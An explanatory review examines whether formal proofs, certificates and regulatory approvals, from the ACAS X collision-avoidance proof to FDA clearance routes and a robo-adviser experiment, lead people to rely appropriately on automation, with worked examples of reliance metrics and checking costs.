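# Do formal guarantees lead people to rely on automation appropriately?

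## What a guarantee states and what appropriate reliance is

Automation is technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls processes, for instance in an aircraft, a car or a hospital. Developers and regulators often introduce it with a guarantee, which states that the system has a certain property under certain conditions. The guarantee may be a mathematical proof, a certificate or an official approval. Pilots, drivers, clinicians and patients may see only the word "certified" or "approved". A question for human factors, the study of how people work with machines, is whether that word helps them use the system where it works and override it where it doesn't.

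ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, has an unusually precise guarantee. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed the system to succeed TCAS, the older system on airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X issues an advisory by voice and display, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out the positions and speeds from which a given advisory is safe. They then used a computer theorem prover to prove that a pilot who follows the advisory from there will not come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, gained European approval in March 2025 and is replacing TCAS.

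A pilot who hears the instruction to climb, and who knows that there is a proof, has a few seconds to obey, look outside first or do something else. What she has learned from the proof depends on its terms.

### The general form

Take away the aviation, and the theorem has a form that many guarantees share:

*For every input in a set D, if the assumptions A hold, then the system model M has the property P.*

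Formal verification mathematically proves such a statement, and the specification is the precise wording of P. Each of the four letters leaves something out.

D is the range of situations. For ACAS X, it contains encounters between two aircraft in which the intruder (the other aircraft) starts inside the safe region for the advisory. It excludes encounters with several intruders and the special advisory that ACAS X has for them. There are also encounters in which no available advisory meets the proved conditions. Jeannin and colleagues found 11 to 14 billion such states in the system's tables, depending on the pilot response time they assumed and the acceleration they allowed.

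A is the list of conditions. The pilot must begin to comply within a set delay, five seconds for most advisories, and must accelerate with at least a quarter of the force of gravity. The intruder must hold its vertical speed, and both aircraft must fly in straight lines as seen from above. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions on the flight paths "weaken the overall safety guarantees". A later proof, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), relaxes one of these restrictions by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder's pilot makes independent choices. If an assumption fails, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that encounter. Nothing in the cockpit has to change when this happens. One of the assumptions is about the user, since the proof covers only a pilot who relies on the advice promptly.

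M is only a model of the equipment people fly with. The ACAS X proof concerns equations of motion and a simplified control program, while the real system picks its advisories from a table of scores. To connect the two, the team checked 648 billion table entries against the proved conditions, which took a computer cluster about eight days. They call this a thorough test "but not a verification", because the system also interpolates between entries and they assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions. Depending on the settings, between 32 and 899 million entries in the development version they checked gave an advisory that failed the conditions when another advisory would have met them. Not all of these were dangerous. The conditions are sufficient for safety, but nobody has shown that they are necessary.

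Models also change, and engineers who revise a design must check its safety again in full unless the original proof carries over. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) shows that it does if the revised program can reach only states that the original could reach. Small edits can break this. For example, a programmer might add two steps that test whether an unused variable is zero and then set it to one. These steps do no harm if they run once, but inside a loop they stop the program on the second pass.

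P, the property, is usually narrower than "safe". The ACAS X theorem is about distance from one other aircraft. It has no term for terrain or needless alarms, though the designers had to trade alarms against collisions so that pilots would accept the system. An over-broad reading of a guarantee takes it to cover properties, conditions, parts or versions that it does not cover.

### What approval attests in aviation, cars and medicine

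Most guarantees are findings by an assessor, and few are theorems. In many of these findings, P is a property of the developer's work or a comparison with an older product.

In aviation, a type certificate is a regulator's finding that an aircraft design complies with the airworthiness regulations. For software, manufacturers generally show compliance through DO-178C, an industry standard. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which the FAA still lists as active, accepts the standard as one means of compliance among others. DO-178C sets objectives for the development process, describes activities that satisfy them, and specifies the evidence that the developer must produce. Software whose failure would have worse consequences is assigned a higher level, which has more demanding objectives. Compliance with the standard therefore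 means that a team planned, built and checked its software with the care required at that level. The standard does not assign a failure rate to any level.

DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C that covers proof, is for developers who use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software. It modifies and adds to the objectives of DO-178C, and the FAA does not accept it as a stand-alone document. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) reports that formal methods earned certification credit on the Airbus A380 before the supplement existed, but that persuading the authorities was not trivial. Even an expert, then, cannot tell from the term "certified software" alone whether a proof was involved. The software may also have been approved under an older edition of the standard, since the FAA lets manufacturers reuse previously approved software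 if its service history is acceptable, and asks for an analysis of the impact when they modify it.

Car certification systems differ mainly in who makes the statement. In the European Union, a national authority has a representative vehicle tested before sale and grants type approval if it meets the regulations. The manufacturer then declares that each car it builds conforms to the approved type. Under self-certification in the United States, the manufacturer states on a label in every vehicle that the vehicle meets federal safety standards. No official approves the car before sale, but the regulator tests samples afterwards and can order a recall. A feature that no federal standard covers has no certification under this system. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, the developer provides a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that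 the product is acceptably safe for a defined use. The standard lists what the argument must address but sets no driving test or pass mark.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes to market for medical devices, including diagnostic software. For 510(k) clearance, the agency must find that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and any differences in technology raise no new kinds of safety question. The comparison may rest on laboratory tests alone. The De Novo route is for new devices of low to moderate risk with no similar device on the market. The agency must find that general rules, or general rules plus special ones for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices, requires scientific evidence that the particular device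 is safe and effective for its stated use. The FDA calls only this last route "approval", and its rules treat it as misleading for a company to present 510(k) clearance as official approval. Since 2022, US law has also let the agency authorise a plan of future changes in advance, so the version in clinical use may differ from the one reviewers examined.

### Trust and reliance

People who publish guarantees generally hope to influence users. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of research on trust between humans and autonomous systems, uses "assurances" to mean anything in a system that affects a user's trust. He includes "certified" and "verified and validated", along with explanations and transparent models. He argues that assurances are all meant to get users to trust the system to operate in a certain way and to act accordingly. He adds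 that most designers of assurances treat trust only informally, which leaves it unclear how well their methods work.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance, and later research still builds on its distinctions. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the automation, leaving it in charge or not checking it. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action, but other factors intervene. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. A person can also rely on someone they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option.

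For this reason, it is better to measure trust and reliance separately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the reliance that participants reported on a questionnaire correlated only moderately with how often they followed an AI system's advice (r = 0.425), and accounted for about 18% of the variation in it. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), Baltes, Speith and colleagues criticise studies that equate acceptance with trust, and point out that many programmers adopt coding assistants even though they doubt their accuracy. Survey responses in which patients say they trust an approved device are therefore weak evidence of what they would do with it.

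How well does trust fit the system? Lee and See separate several ways in which it can fail to.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability. It tends to produce misuse, in which people inadvertently violate one of the automation's critical assumptions and so rely on it inappropriately. In the notation above, they rely on it while A is false. Trust that falls short of capability tends to produce disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

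Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A patient's trust has low resolution if they trust every device the FDA allows on the market equally, whether it got there by being substantially equivalent to an existing device or on its own clinical evidence.

Trust is functionally specific if it attaches to particular functions and modes rather than the whole machine, and temporally specific if it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Relying appropriately on a guarantee requires both, because a proof may cover one verified component (a part proved separately), and its assumptions can hold one minute and fail the next. A driver who trusts the car as a whole can't adjust to these limits, even if her general opinion of it is accurate.

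Lee and See also distinguish three things that trust can rest on: a system's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Users can see performance for themselves, but they cannot see process. A proof or a DO-178C finding is mostly information about process, so users have to accept it on the authority of whoever issued it. Baltes and colleagues report a distinction from philosophy between justified trust, which is supported by good evidence, and well-grounded trust, which matches what the trusted party can really do. Trust can be justified without being well grounded. A genuine certificate is good evidence, but a user who misjudges its scope can still give the system trust it does not deserve.

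### Scoring reliance

Reliance is appropriate when a person relies on a system where it is right and overrides it where it is wrong. Overreliance is following the system, or not checking it, where it is wrong or outside its conditions. To measure appropriate reliance, Schemmer and colleagues have participants decide alone, see the advice, and decide again, and they score only the cases where the first decision disagreed with the advice. They argue that simply counting how often people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice would include people who already had the right answer and saw it confirmed, which does not show reliance.

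Suppose that one clinician makes 20 yes-or-no diagnoses in this way:

| First decision | Advice | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was initially wrong and received correct advice adopts it. Here it is 4 out of 6, or 0.67. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was initially right and received wrong advice resists it, here 1 out of 4, or 0.25. A simple count of agreement with correct advice gives a higher figure, 12 out of 14, but it includes eight cases in which the clinician was already right and the advice changed nothing.

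The two ratios also reveal changes in reliance that accuracy hides. Alone, the clinician was right 12 times and the system 14 times; together they were right 13 times. Suppose a certificate on the screen leads the clinician to defer to the system in every disagreement. Relative AI reliance rises to 1, relative self-reliance falls to 0, and the number of correct decisions rises from 13 to 14. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would call the certificate a success, even though the clinician no longer catches the system's errors and could be left out. If the clinician had instead resisted wrong advice three times out of four, with everything else as in the table, they would have been right 15 times together, more than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for that outcome.

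Appropriate reliance is not always attainable. A person can judge when to rely on a system only if its errors follow a pattern they could notice. Otherwise, the best policy is to always follow whichever is right more often, the person or the system. Some guarantees could help people judge individual cases, because a clear statement of D and A identifies the cases that deserve a second look.

Scores from different studies need to be compared with care because the same decisions can score differently under different definitions of overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement on measures. One definition in the review is the share of all initial disagreements in which a person abandons a right answer for wrong advice, which gives the clinician 3 out of 10 (30%). Defining overreliance as the complement of relative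 self-reliance gives 3 out of 4 (75%). The older approach counts every acceptance of wrong advice, including the cases in which the clinician was wrong from the start, and gives 5 out of 6 (83%).

Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly crowd workers. The common interventions they list include explanations, second opinions and displays of uncertainty, but not certificates or proofs. The ratios are of limited use for studying pilots and drivers because they require a first decision made without help. A driver who has handed the steering to the car makes no such decision, so researchers have to record instead whether she watches the road and how soon she takes over when the system fails.

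## How far a guarantee should change reliance, in theory

How often a driver should look up at the road, or a clinician should review the software's diagnosis, depends on how often the system fails, how much harm a missed failure does, and how much time or effort a check takes. Engineers' models of supervision work roughly this way. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes them as assuming that people are more likely to take in information when it is more valuable to them and takes less time or effort to get. A guarantee concerns one of these factors, the probability of failure.

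### A worked example

Suppose a system fails in 1% of uses. The user loses 500 from a missed failure, in whatever units the user cares about, and 2 from each check, which always catches the failure. Without checks, the expected loss is 0.01 × 500 = 5 per use. This is more than the loss of 2 from checking, so the user should check every time.

Now suppose that the developer proves something about the system and the proof removes 70% of the failures. The expected loss without checks falls to 1.5, which is less than the price of a check, so the user should stop checking. If the proof removes only 50%, the expected loss is 2.5 and she should carry on. In general, let *p* be the original probability of failure, *L* the cost of a missed failure, *c* the cost of a check and *r* the share of failures that the proof removes. Checking pays as long as

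(1 − *r*) × *p* × *L* > *c*

With these numbers, the turning point is at *r* = 60%.

A reader who takes the proof as total believes that *r* is 100%, so she stops checking in both cases. At 70%, a well-informed user would also stop. At 50%, stopping is a mistake, and it raises her average cost from 2 per use before the proof to 2.5 after it, even though the system has become safer. A well-informed user would keep checking at 50%, and her average cost would stay at 2. She gains nothing from the proof because her checks would have caught the failures that it rules out.

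All this assumes that the remaining failures could occur in any use, but they may be concentrated where the proof's conditions don't hold. If they all occur in one tenth of uses, and the user can recognise those uses, she checks only those, at an average cost of 0.2.

| Failures removed | Expected loss without checks | Cost to a user who knows *r* | Cost to a user who takes the proof as total | Cost to a user who knows where failures remain |
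|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 2 (checks) | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 1.5 (stops) | 1.5 | 0.2 |

In this example, it is worth far more to know where the proof stops than to know how many failures it removes.

How much a proof should change a user's reliance also depends on where the 1% came from. A proof makes failures rarer only if developers fix the faults they find while proving, though a user may also lower her estimate because the proof rules out a failure she had thought possible. But if the 1% comes from a long field record of the same version that the proof covers, the record already reflects everything the proof guarantees, and she should rely on the system as much as before.

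### Five over-broad readings

A reader who accepts that a proved system can fail can still overestimate *r* by assuming that the guarantee covers more than it does in just one of five ways.

One mistake is to infer from a proof of a single property that a system is safe overall. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, give the example of a robo-adviser, a program that advises clients on investments without a human adviser. A proof could establish that it recommends a low-risk portfolio to every risk-averse client. A client who concludes from this that her savings are safe goes beyond what was proved, because the property does not cover fees, fraud or a fall in the whole market.

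Even an expert can describe a property as broader than it is. According to Tausch and colleagues, the proof would mean that only clients who say they are comfortable with risk get riskier portfolios. Under their formula, a risk-averse client's portfolio is low-risk, and a risk-seeking client's portfolio may be high-risk. The formula permits any portfolio for a client who is neither, so the description matches it only if every client is one or the other.

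A reader may also extend a guarantee about a component to the whole system. Suppose a manufacturer proves that an infusion pump's software computes the right dose from the numbers it receives. The pump can still deliver the wrong dose if the keypad registers a double press or the motor sticks. A nurse who stops comparing the flow with the prescription because of the proof is relying on it for the keypad and motor, which it doesn't cover.

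A formal proof is about a formula that represents the program, but Tausch and colleagues extend its guarantee to the physical world. They write that a system verified for all inputs is "guaranteed to work correctly in all situations during its real-world operation". In the proof, a portfolio counts as low-risk if it meets a definition written beforehand. If bonds that had been steady for years lose a fifth of their value, the cautious client loses money even though the theorem still holds.

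Another mistake is to apply a guarantee beyond its stated conditions. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, imagine a program that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If two patients both want at least 90% accuracy, the program meets that standard for a patient with light skin but not for one with dark skin. Suppose assessors tested the program only on light skin and said so on the certificate. The certificate is accurate, but a patient with dark skin who relies on the 95% figure is applying it outside its conditions.

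Finally, a reader may apply a guarantee for one version to later ones. Software updates can change performance, but it can also change when the program stays the same. Schlicker and colleagues mention software that detects viruses and becomes less accurate as a virus mutates. Users may not adjust to such changes. In the experiment reported in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the automation's reliability changed from block to block. Its initial reliability affected participants' trust, but their trust then fell in both groups instead of following the changes. The experiment involved no guarantee, but a certificate for the first version might give people another reason to keep their first impression.

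Any of these readings can be harmless, because reliance goes wrong only when the reader's estimate of *r* is on one side of the turning point and the true value is on the other. A person can therefore fail a test of what a guarantee covers and still rely on the system correctly, so understanding and reliance need separate tests.

### Psychological accounts

The arithmetic describes how a well-informed user would behave. Psychologists have several accounts of what people do instead, and these differ on whether the content of a guarantee affects people's behaviour at all.

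In signalling theory, a provider knows more about its product than the buyer does, and can narrow that gap by doing something visible that reveals what kind of provider it is. In the version economists use, this works only if sending the signal would not be worthwhile for a poor provider. Tausch and colleagues argue that certificates can signal both a system's properties and the provider's intention to be open about them. A proof should then earn more trust than a certificate, provided users know that it is harder to obtain. But users may come to trust the company as much as the property, and people who trust a company easily extend that trust to everything it makes.

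The elaboration likelihood model, from research on persuasion, distinguishes a central route, where a person weighs the argument, from a peripheral route, where she relies on something simpler, such as a seal. Tausch and colleagues point out that a certificate can work by either route. A hurried user would respond to the seal and ignore the certificate's terms, so a proof that removes 50% of failures would affect her as much as one that removes 70%. A user with time and a reason to think would respond to the terms. Tausch and colleagues also describe an earlier proposal of a "trust tipping point", above which labels no longer add to trust. If that is right, a certificate should add little trust in a machine that people already trust.

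Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model adapts theories of how people judge one another's personality. Nobody can observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues such as test results, a certificate or the look of the screen. The inference is accurate only if the cues are relevant and available, and the user detects them and interprets them correctly. A list of operating conditions in a car's manual is relevant and available, but a driver who never opens the manual doesn't detect it. A driver who reads "motorways only" and still relies on the system through roadworks may have misinterpreted that limit.

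In this model, trustworthiness is relative to a person's own standards, and a certificate is a secondary cue, meaning that it conveys someone else's judgement, based on that other person's standards. Schlicker and colleagues describe how such cues pass from one person to the next. A designer may measure a program's accuracy, its precision (how many of its alarms are real) and its recall (how many real cases it catches), but send the certifier only the accuracy. The certifier checks the system against a list of criteria and issues a label. A manager sees the label and recommends the system to the staff. Each person saves the next one work but can leave out a condition of the guarantee. If conditions are lost in this way, the user at the end of the chain will know least about where the guarantee applies.

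*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns designers about prominent but irrelevant cues, which shape trust without reflecting anything that makes a system trustworthy. It accepts cues from outside the development process if they provide supporting evidence. By this standard, a certificate can be good evidence for the property it covers but irrelevant to the system's other properties.

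Some people may think of machines as either perfect or broken. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) describes this "perfect automation schema" as high expectations at first and little forgiveness after a failure. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire for it and reported two studies in which people worked with imperfect automated aids. High expectations and all-or-none thinking were only weakly correlated, so the two may not belong together, and only all-or-none thinking was associated with a loss of trust after errors. Given a partial guarantee, someone who sees machines as perfect or broken would treat *r* as 100% until the first failure and dismiss the proof afterwards. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*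 suggests the schema as a reason people often underestimate imperfect aids, so a guarantee could lead to disuse as well as overreliance.

Expectation violation is a similar idea, but it depends more on the promise than on a person's general view of machines. On this view, people lose more trust the further a result falls below what they expected, so a failure should reduce trust in a guaranteed system more than in an ordinary one. Tausch and colleagues tested this with investments that succeeded or failed. Huber and colleagues found that high expectations did not predict the loss of trust, which counts against the simplest version of the idea. But they measured what people expect of automation in general, and a specific promise may have a different effect.

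### Why rare failures are hard to catch

A good guarantee leaves fewer failures to notice, and their rarity makes the remaining ones harder to catch. In the worked example, 37% of users would see no failure in their first 100 uses of the original system. The proof removes half the failures, which raises that figure to 61%. Most people who wrongly believe the proof rules out all failures would therefore see nothing in their first 100 uses to correct them.

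Operators learn little from experience about how often a very reliable system fails. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. A pilot who flies 20,000 hours in her career has about a 1 in 500 chance of experiencing such a failure.

False suspicions add to the difficulty. Suppose that a person monitoring a system notices 90% of its failures but also wrongly suspects 5% of its sound results. About 15% of her suspicions are right if the system fails in 1% of uses, but only about 5% are right if it fails in 0.3%. She will probably learn to doubt herself as the system improves, even though she is just as skilled as before.

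Researchers call insufficient monitoring complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives three conditions on which most definitions agree: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effects on performance. Their participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was. They caught fewer when they had other tasks to do at the same time, as pilots and clinicians usually do. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* also describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand, so the rarity of failures is only part of the reason people miss them.

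None of these experiments involved a guarantee, and later work has qualified their findings. Calling someone complacent requires knowing how often she should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated this for a flight simulation with several tasks and found that the best pattern of looking was the same at every level of reliability. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. In the worked example, by contrast, the best policy depends on the failure rate. Looking less often after reading a certificate may therefore be complacent or sensible, depending on the job.

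Attitudes toward automation poorly predict who will miss its failures. Lee and See cite a study of automation whose reliability stayed constant, in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of failures and low scorers detected only 18.7%. It is also unclear whether more reliable automation makes people's minds wander more. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* predicted that it would but found no such link, though the study tested only 16 volunteers from the researchers' own aerospace laboratory.

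Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for people. If he is right, the worked example is too favorable to the user, because it assumes that a check always catches the failure. Suppose that checks caught every failure before the proof, but catch only 70% after it because failures have become so rare. With the proof that removes half the failures, a user who doesn't check loses 2.5 per use. A check would save 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 of that, less than the 2 it takes to check. A well-informed user therefore stops checking and loses 2.5 per use, compared with 2 before the proof. She is worse off even though she understood the guarantee, so a better-worded certificate can't help her, though an alarm or a second system might.

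An organisation with a guarantee may also hand over more of the task to the machine. An analysis of 18 studies found that more automation went with better routine performance and less work, but also with worse performance when the automation failed and less awareness of what was going on. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends this earlier finding, which it calls the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) had tested for the effect among licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. With more automation, the crews performed no worse after a failure and their awareness improved.

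Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant had failed, while the automated system that guided the crews kept working. This is a serious objection for guarantees, because the danger is that people rely on a guaranteed system when it is wrong. They add that each condition had only eight crews, and that the crews' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. They concede that their 18 studies lacked real operators in complex workplaces, so the question is still open for the people who use certified systems.

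People may also rely on one aid to catch the errors of another. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants watched for conflicts between aircraft using an automated system and a simpler aid that highlighted aircraft. When the simpler aid failed too, they were worse at noticing that the automated system had failed, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention. Having both could help as long as the simpler aid stays reliable. A developer who can prove only one component correct might do well to choose the one that people use for checking.

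### Predictions that data could refute

These accounts can fit almost any result unless researchers decide beforehand what would count against them. Using the worked example, researchers could give one group a proof that removes 50% of failures and another a proof that removes 70%, with the costs as above. If people calculate whether checking is worthwhile, only the second group stops checking, and it starts again when a missed failure costs 1,000 instead of 500. If people treat any proof as ruling out all failures, both groups stop checking, even at the higher cost. If both groups keep checking at either cost, the proofs have not affected their reliance.

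Researchers can test whether people use a seal as a shortcut, instead of reading the terms of the guarantee, by varying those terms and the time people have to read them. If people do use the shortcut, hurried readers should respond in the same way to a seal backed by a narrow proof, a broad proof or no proof. If hurried readers adjust to the terms as well as unhurried readers do, the shortcut explanation is wrong.

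Several of the accounts assume that a guarantee affects reliance through trust. In Israelsen's theory, assurances cannot affect behaviour directly, and Tausch and colleagues predicted that trust would fully account for any effect of certificates and proofs on how much people invest. A guarantee that changed reliance without changing trust would contradict these accounts but not the arithmetic, which requires only a change in the user's estimate of failure.

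A failure outside a guarantee's stated conditions could help distinguish between two explanations for lost trust, expectation violation and all-or-none thinking. A reader who knew the conditions was promised nothing about that case, so she should lose little trust if expectation violation is the cause. If the cause is all-or-none thinking, she should lose as much trust as if the proved property itself had failed.

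To test whether a guarantee makes people complacent, researchers can show a certificate to one group but not another and have both monitor automation with identical failures. If the group that sees the certificate misses more failures, belief in the guarantee contributes to complacency, and clearer wording might reduce it. If both groups miss the same number, the complacency comes from the work of monitoring, and changing the certificate won't help.

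## Experiments that tell people an AI system is certified or proved

Few researchers have shown a guarantee to one group of people, withheld it from another and compared how the groups behaved. Such an experiment requires computer scientists who can prove properties of programs and psychologists who study trust, and the two seldom work together. Research on auditing AI has a similar gap. As Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, it has concentrated on documents for regulators and experts, with little work on how the public could learn the results of an audit.

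Researchers also have few real certificates to use in experiments. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Black Boxes* that AI has no official, internationally accepted label. Most experiments therefore put a seal on an invented system and ask members of the public, not pilots or clinicians, to respond to it. Only two of the studies below include a mathematical proof, and the others test certificates or seals.

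### A robo-adviser with a proof

In December 2024 and January 2025, Tausch and colleagues ran an online experiment with 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and were using an online bank to invest some of it. Each participant had one of four advisers. Three were versions of a robo-adviser called FinBot. One had no assurance, one had a certificate from TÜV (a German agency best known for inspecting cars), and one had a formal proof. The fourth adviser was a certified human called Holger Müller.

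Participants in the certificate group read that FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but that this did not ensure it functioned correctly. Those in the proof group read that FinBot had been formally proved to function correctly, but that this did not ensure that it met the necessary standards or followed appropriate processes. A simulated web page gave the details. Participants then answered questions about their experience and preferences, saw a portfolio of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies, and decided how much to invest. Any money they did not invest would go into an account that lost value to inflation and charges.

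| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certificate | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, proof | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certificate | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither assurance raised trust in FinBot. The proof group had the lowest average trust of the four groups, but the differences between the three versions of FinBot were well within what chance could produce. Ratings of mistrust and dependability also hardly differed.

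People who had read about the proof did feel that they understood FinBot better than those given no assurance. They agreed more with statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works". Tausch and colleagues describe this as a clearer mental model, although they measured only how well participants thought they understood FinBot, and the proof group had an extra paragraph to read about it. If a proof makes people feel they understand a system better without increasing their knowledge, it could do harm, because they would have less reason to look up the limits of the guarantee.

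The investment results are harder to interpret because the title and abstract seem to disagree. The title raises the possibility that verification is "decisive for investment behavior", but the abstract reports almost no effect on anything. The word "decisive" is based on the median investments, which were €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 with the other two versions of FinBot. But the difference was not close to significant in a test on averages (p = 0.54) or a test on ranks (p = 0.42). The abstract also gives the inheritance as €10,000, which must be a mistake, because nobody could have invested €65,000 out of it and both the description of the method and the response scale give €100,000.

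The medians probably exaggerate the difference between the groups because people favoured round numbers. Amounts such as €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000 were popular, so a few people choosing the next round number can shift a group's median by thousands of euros. On average, the proof group invested €4,346 more than the group with no assurance. Individual amounts had a standard deviation of about €31,360, so with groups of 133 and 129 people, the true average effect could plausibly be anything from about €3,200 less to €11,900 more. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter. It also doesn't support Tausch and colleagues' suggestion that seals may influence behaviour unconsciously without changing reported trust, because it didn't establish that behaviour changed.

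They had predicted that assurance would raise trust and that trust would raise investment. Assurance did not raise trust, but people who trusted their adviser more did invest more, and trust accounted for 24% of the variation in the amounts invested. Participants invested significantly more with the human adviser, Müller (€59,696 on average), than with the three versions of FinBot combined (about €54,100), even though they had read that Müller's certificate did not ensure that he worked correctly.

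### Would investing more have been appropriate?

Even if the proof had persuaded people to invest more, it would still be unclear whether they were relying on FinBot appropriately. The proof showed that FinBot takes a client's preferences into account, but it did not cover returns. It would give some reason to invest more to a cautious client who had feared that a robo-adviser would ignore her wishes, but almost none to a client who would accept any level of risk. Tausch and colleagues compared the average investment of each group and had no standard for what any individual should have invested, so a higher average could have combined good decisions by some people with overreliance by others.

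Another complication is that every adviser's portfolio had the same description, which mixed high-risk and low-risk investments. A cautious participant in the proof group might have noticed the cryptocurrencies and concluded that FinBot had ignored her answers after all.

The researchers' wording was also broader than the guaranteed property. Participants read of "formal guarantees for its correct functioning", which sounds like much more than attention to their preferences. The paper also credits verification with "an absolute level of reliability". A participant who thought FinBot was proved safe for her savings would have read the guarantee too broadly, but the description encouraged that reading. If investment had risen, nobody could have told whether participants had misunderstood the guarantee or had correctly understood the researchers' broad description of it.

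Researchers could distinguish these with a task that lets people check each recommended portfolio for its match with their preferences and for its fees. Someone who understood a proof about preferences would stop checking the match but keep checking the fees, while someone who stopped checking both would have read the proof too broadly. The follow-up that Tausch and colleagues plan would help with other problems by adding payments that depend on the decision, a measure of investment that is less open to uncontrolled variation, and a longer explanation of formal verification.

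### News of a gain or a loss

After investing, participants learned what had happened over the next five imaginary years. Half read that their adviser had made 10% a year and half that it had lost 3% a year, partly because of the market and partly because of the investment strategy. The gain or loss affected their trust far more than the certificate or the proof did. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss. Average ratings of dependability, on a scale from 1 to 7, were 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss.

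Tausch and colleagues did not find the backlash they had predicted, in which people would lose more trust after a failed investment if the assurance had been stronger. The loss of trust varied slightly across the four advisers (p = 0.038), but follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between any two of them, and trust appeared to fall most for the human adviser. Mistrust and dependability showed no such variation.

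This is a weak test of expectation violation, because the loss did not break the guarantee. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to tell some participants that FinBot had bought risky shares for a client who asked for safe ones. The experiment does show that people readily judge an adviser by results. Tausch and colleagues worry that people could trust an untested robo-adviser too much in a good market and lose justified trust in a well-verified one when the market is bad.

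### When people use the certified system

In one study, 644 participants used either a reliable or an unreliable version of an AI system that identifies bacterial infestations. Some were told that their version was certified, and they could compare the certificate with their own experience. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, participants who had not yet used the system gave it an average trust score of 3.53 if it was certified and 3.19 if it was not. They were also less vigilant towards the certified system (3.67 compared with 3.87). These scores reflect attitudes, because participants had not yet had anything to check.

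After people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability was the strongest predictor of both. This is reassuring about guarantees for systems whose faults soon become obvious. But people may take much longer to correct a false impression of a system that rarely fails, as the worked example in the previous section showed.

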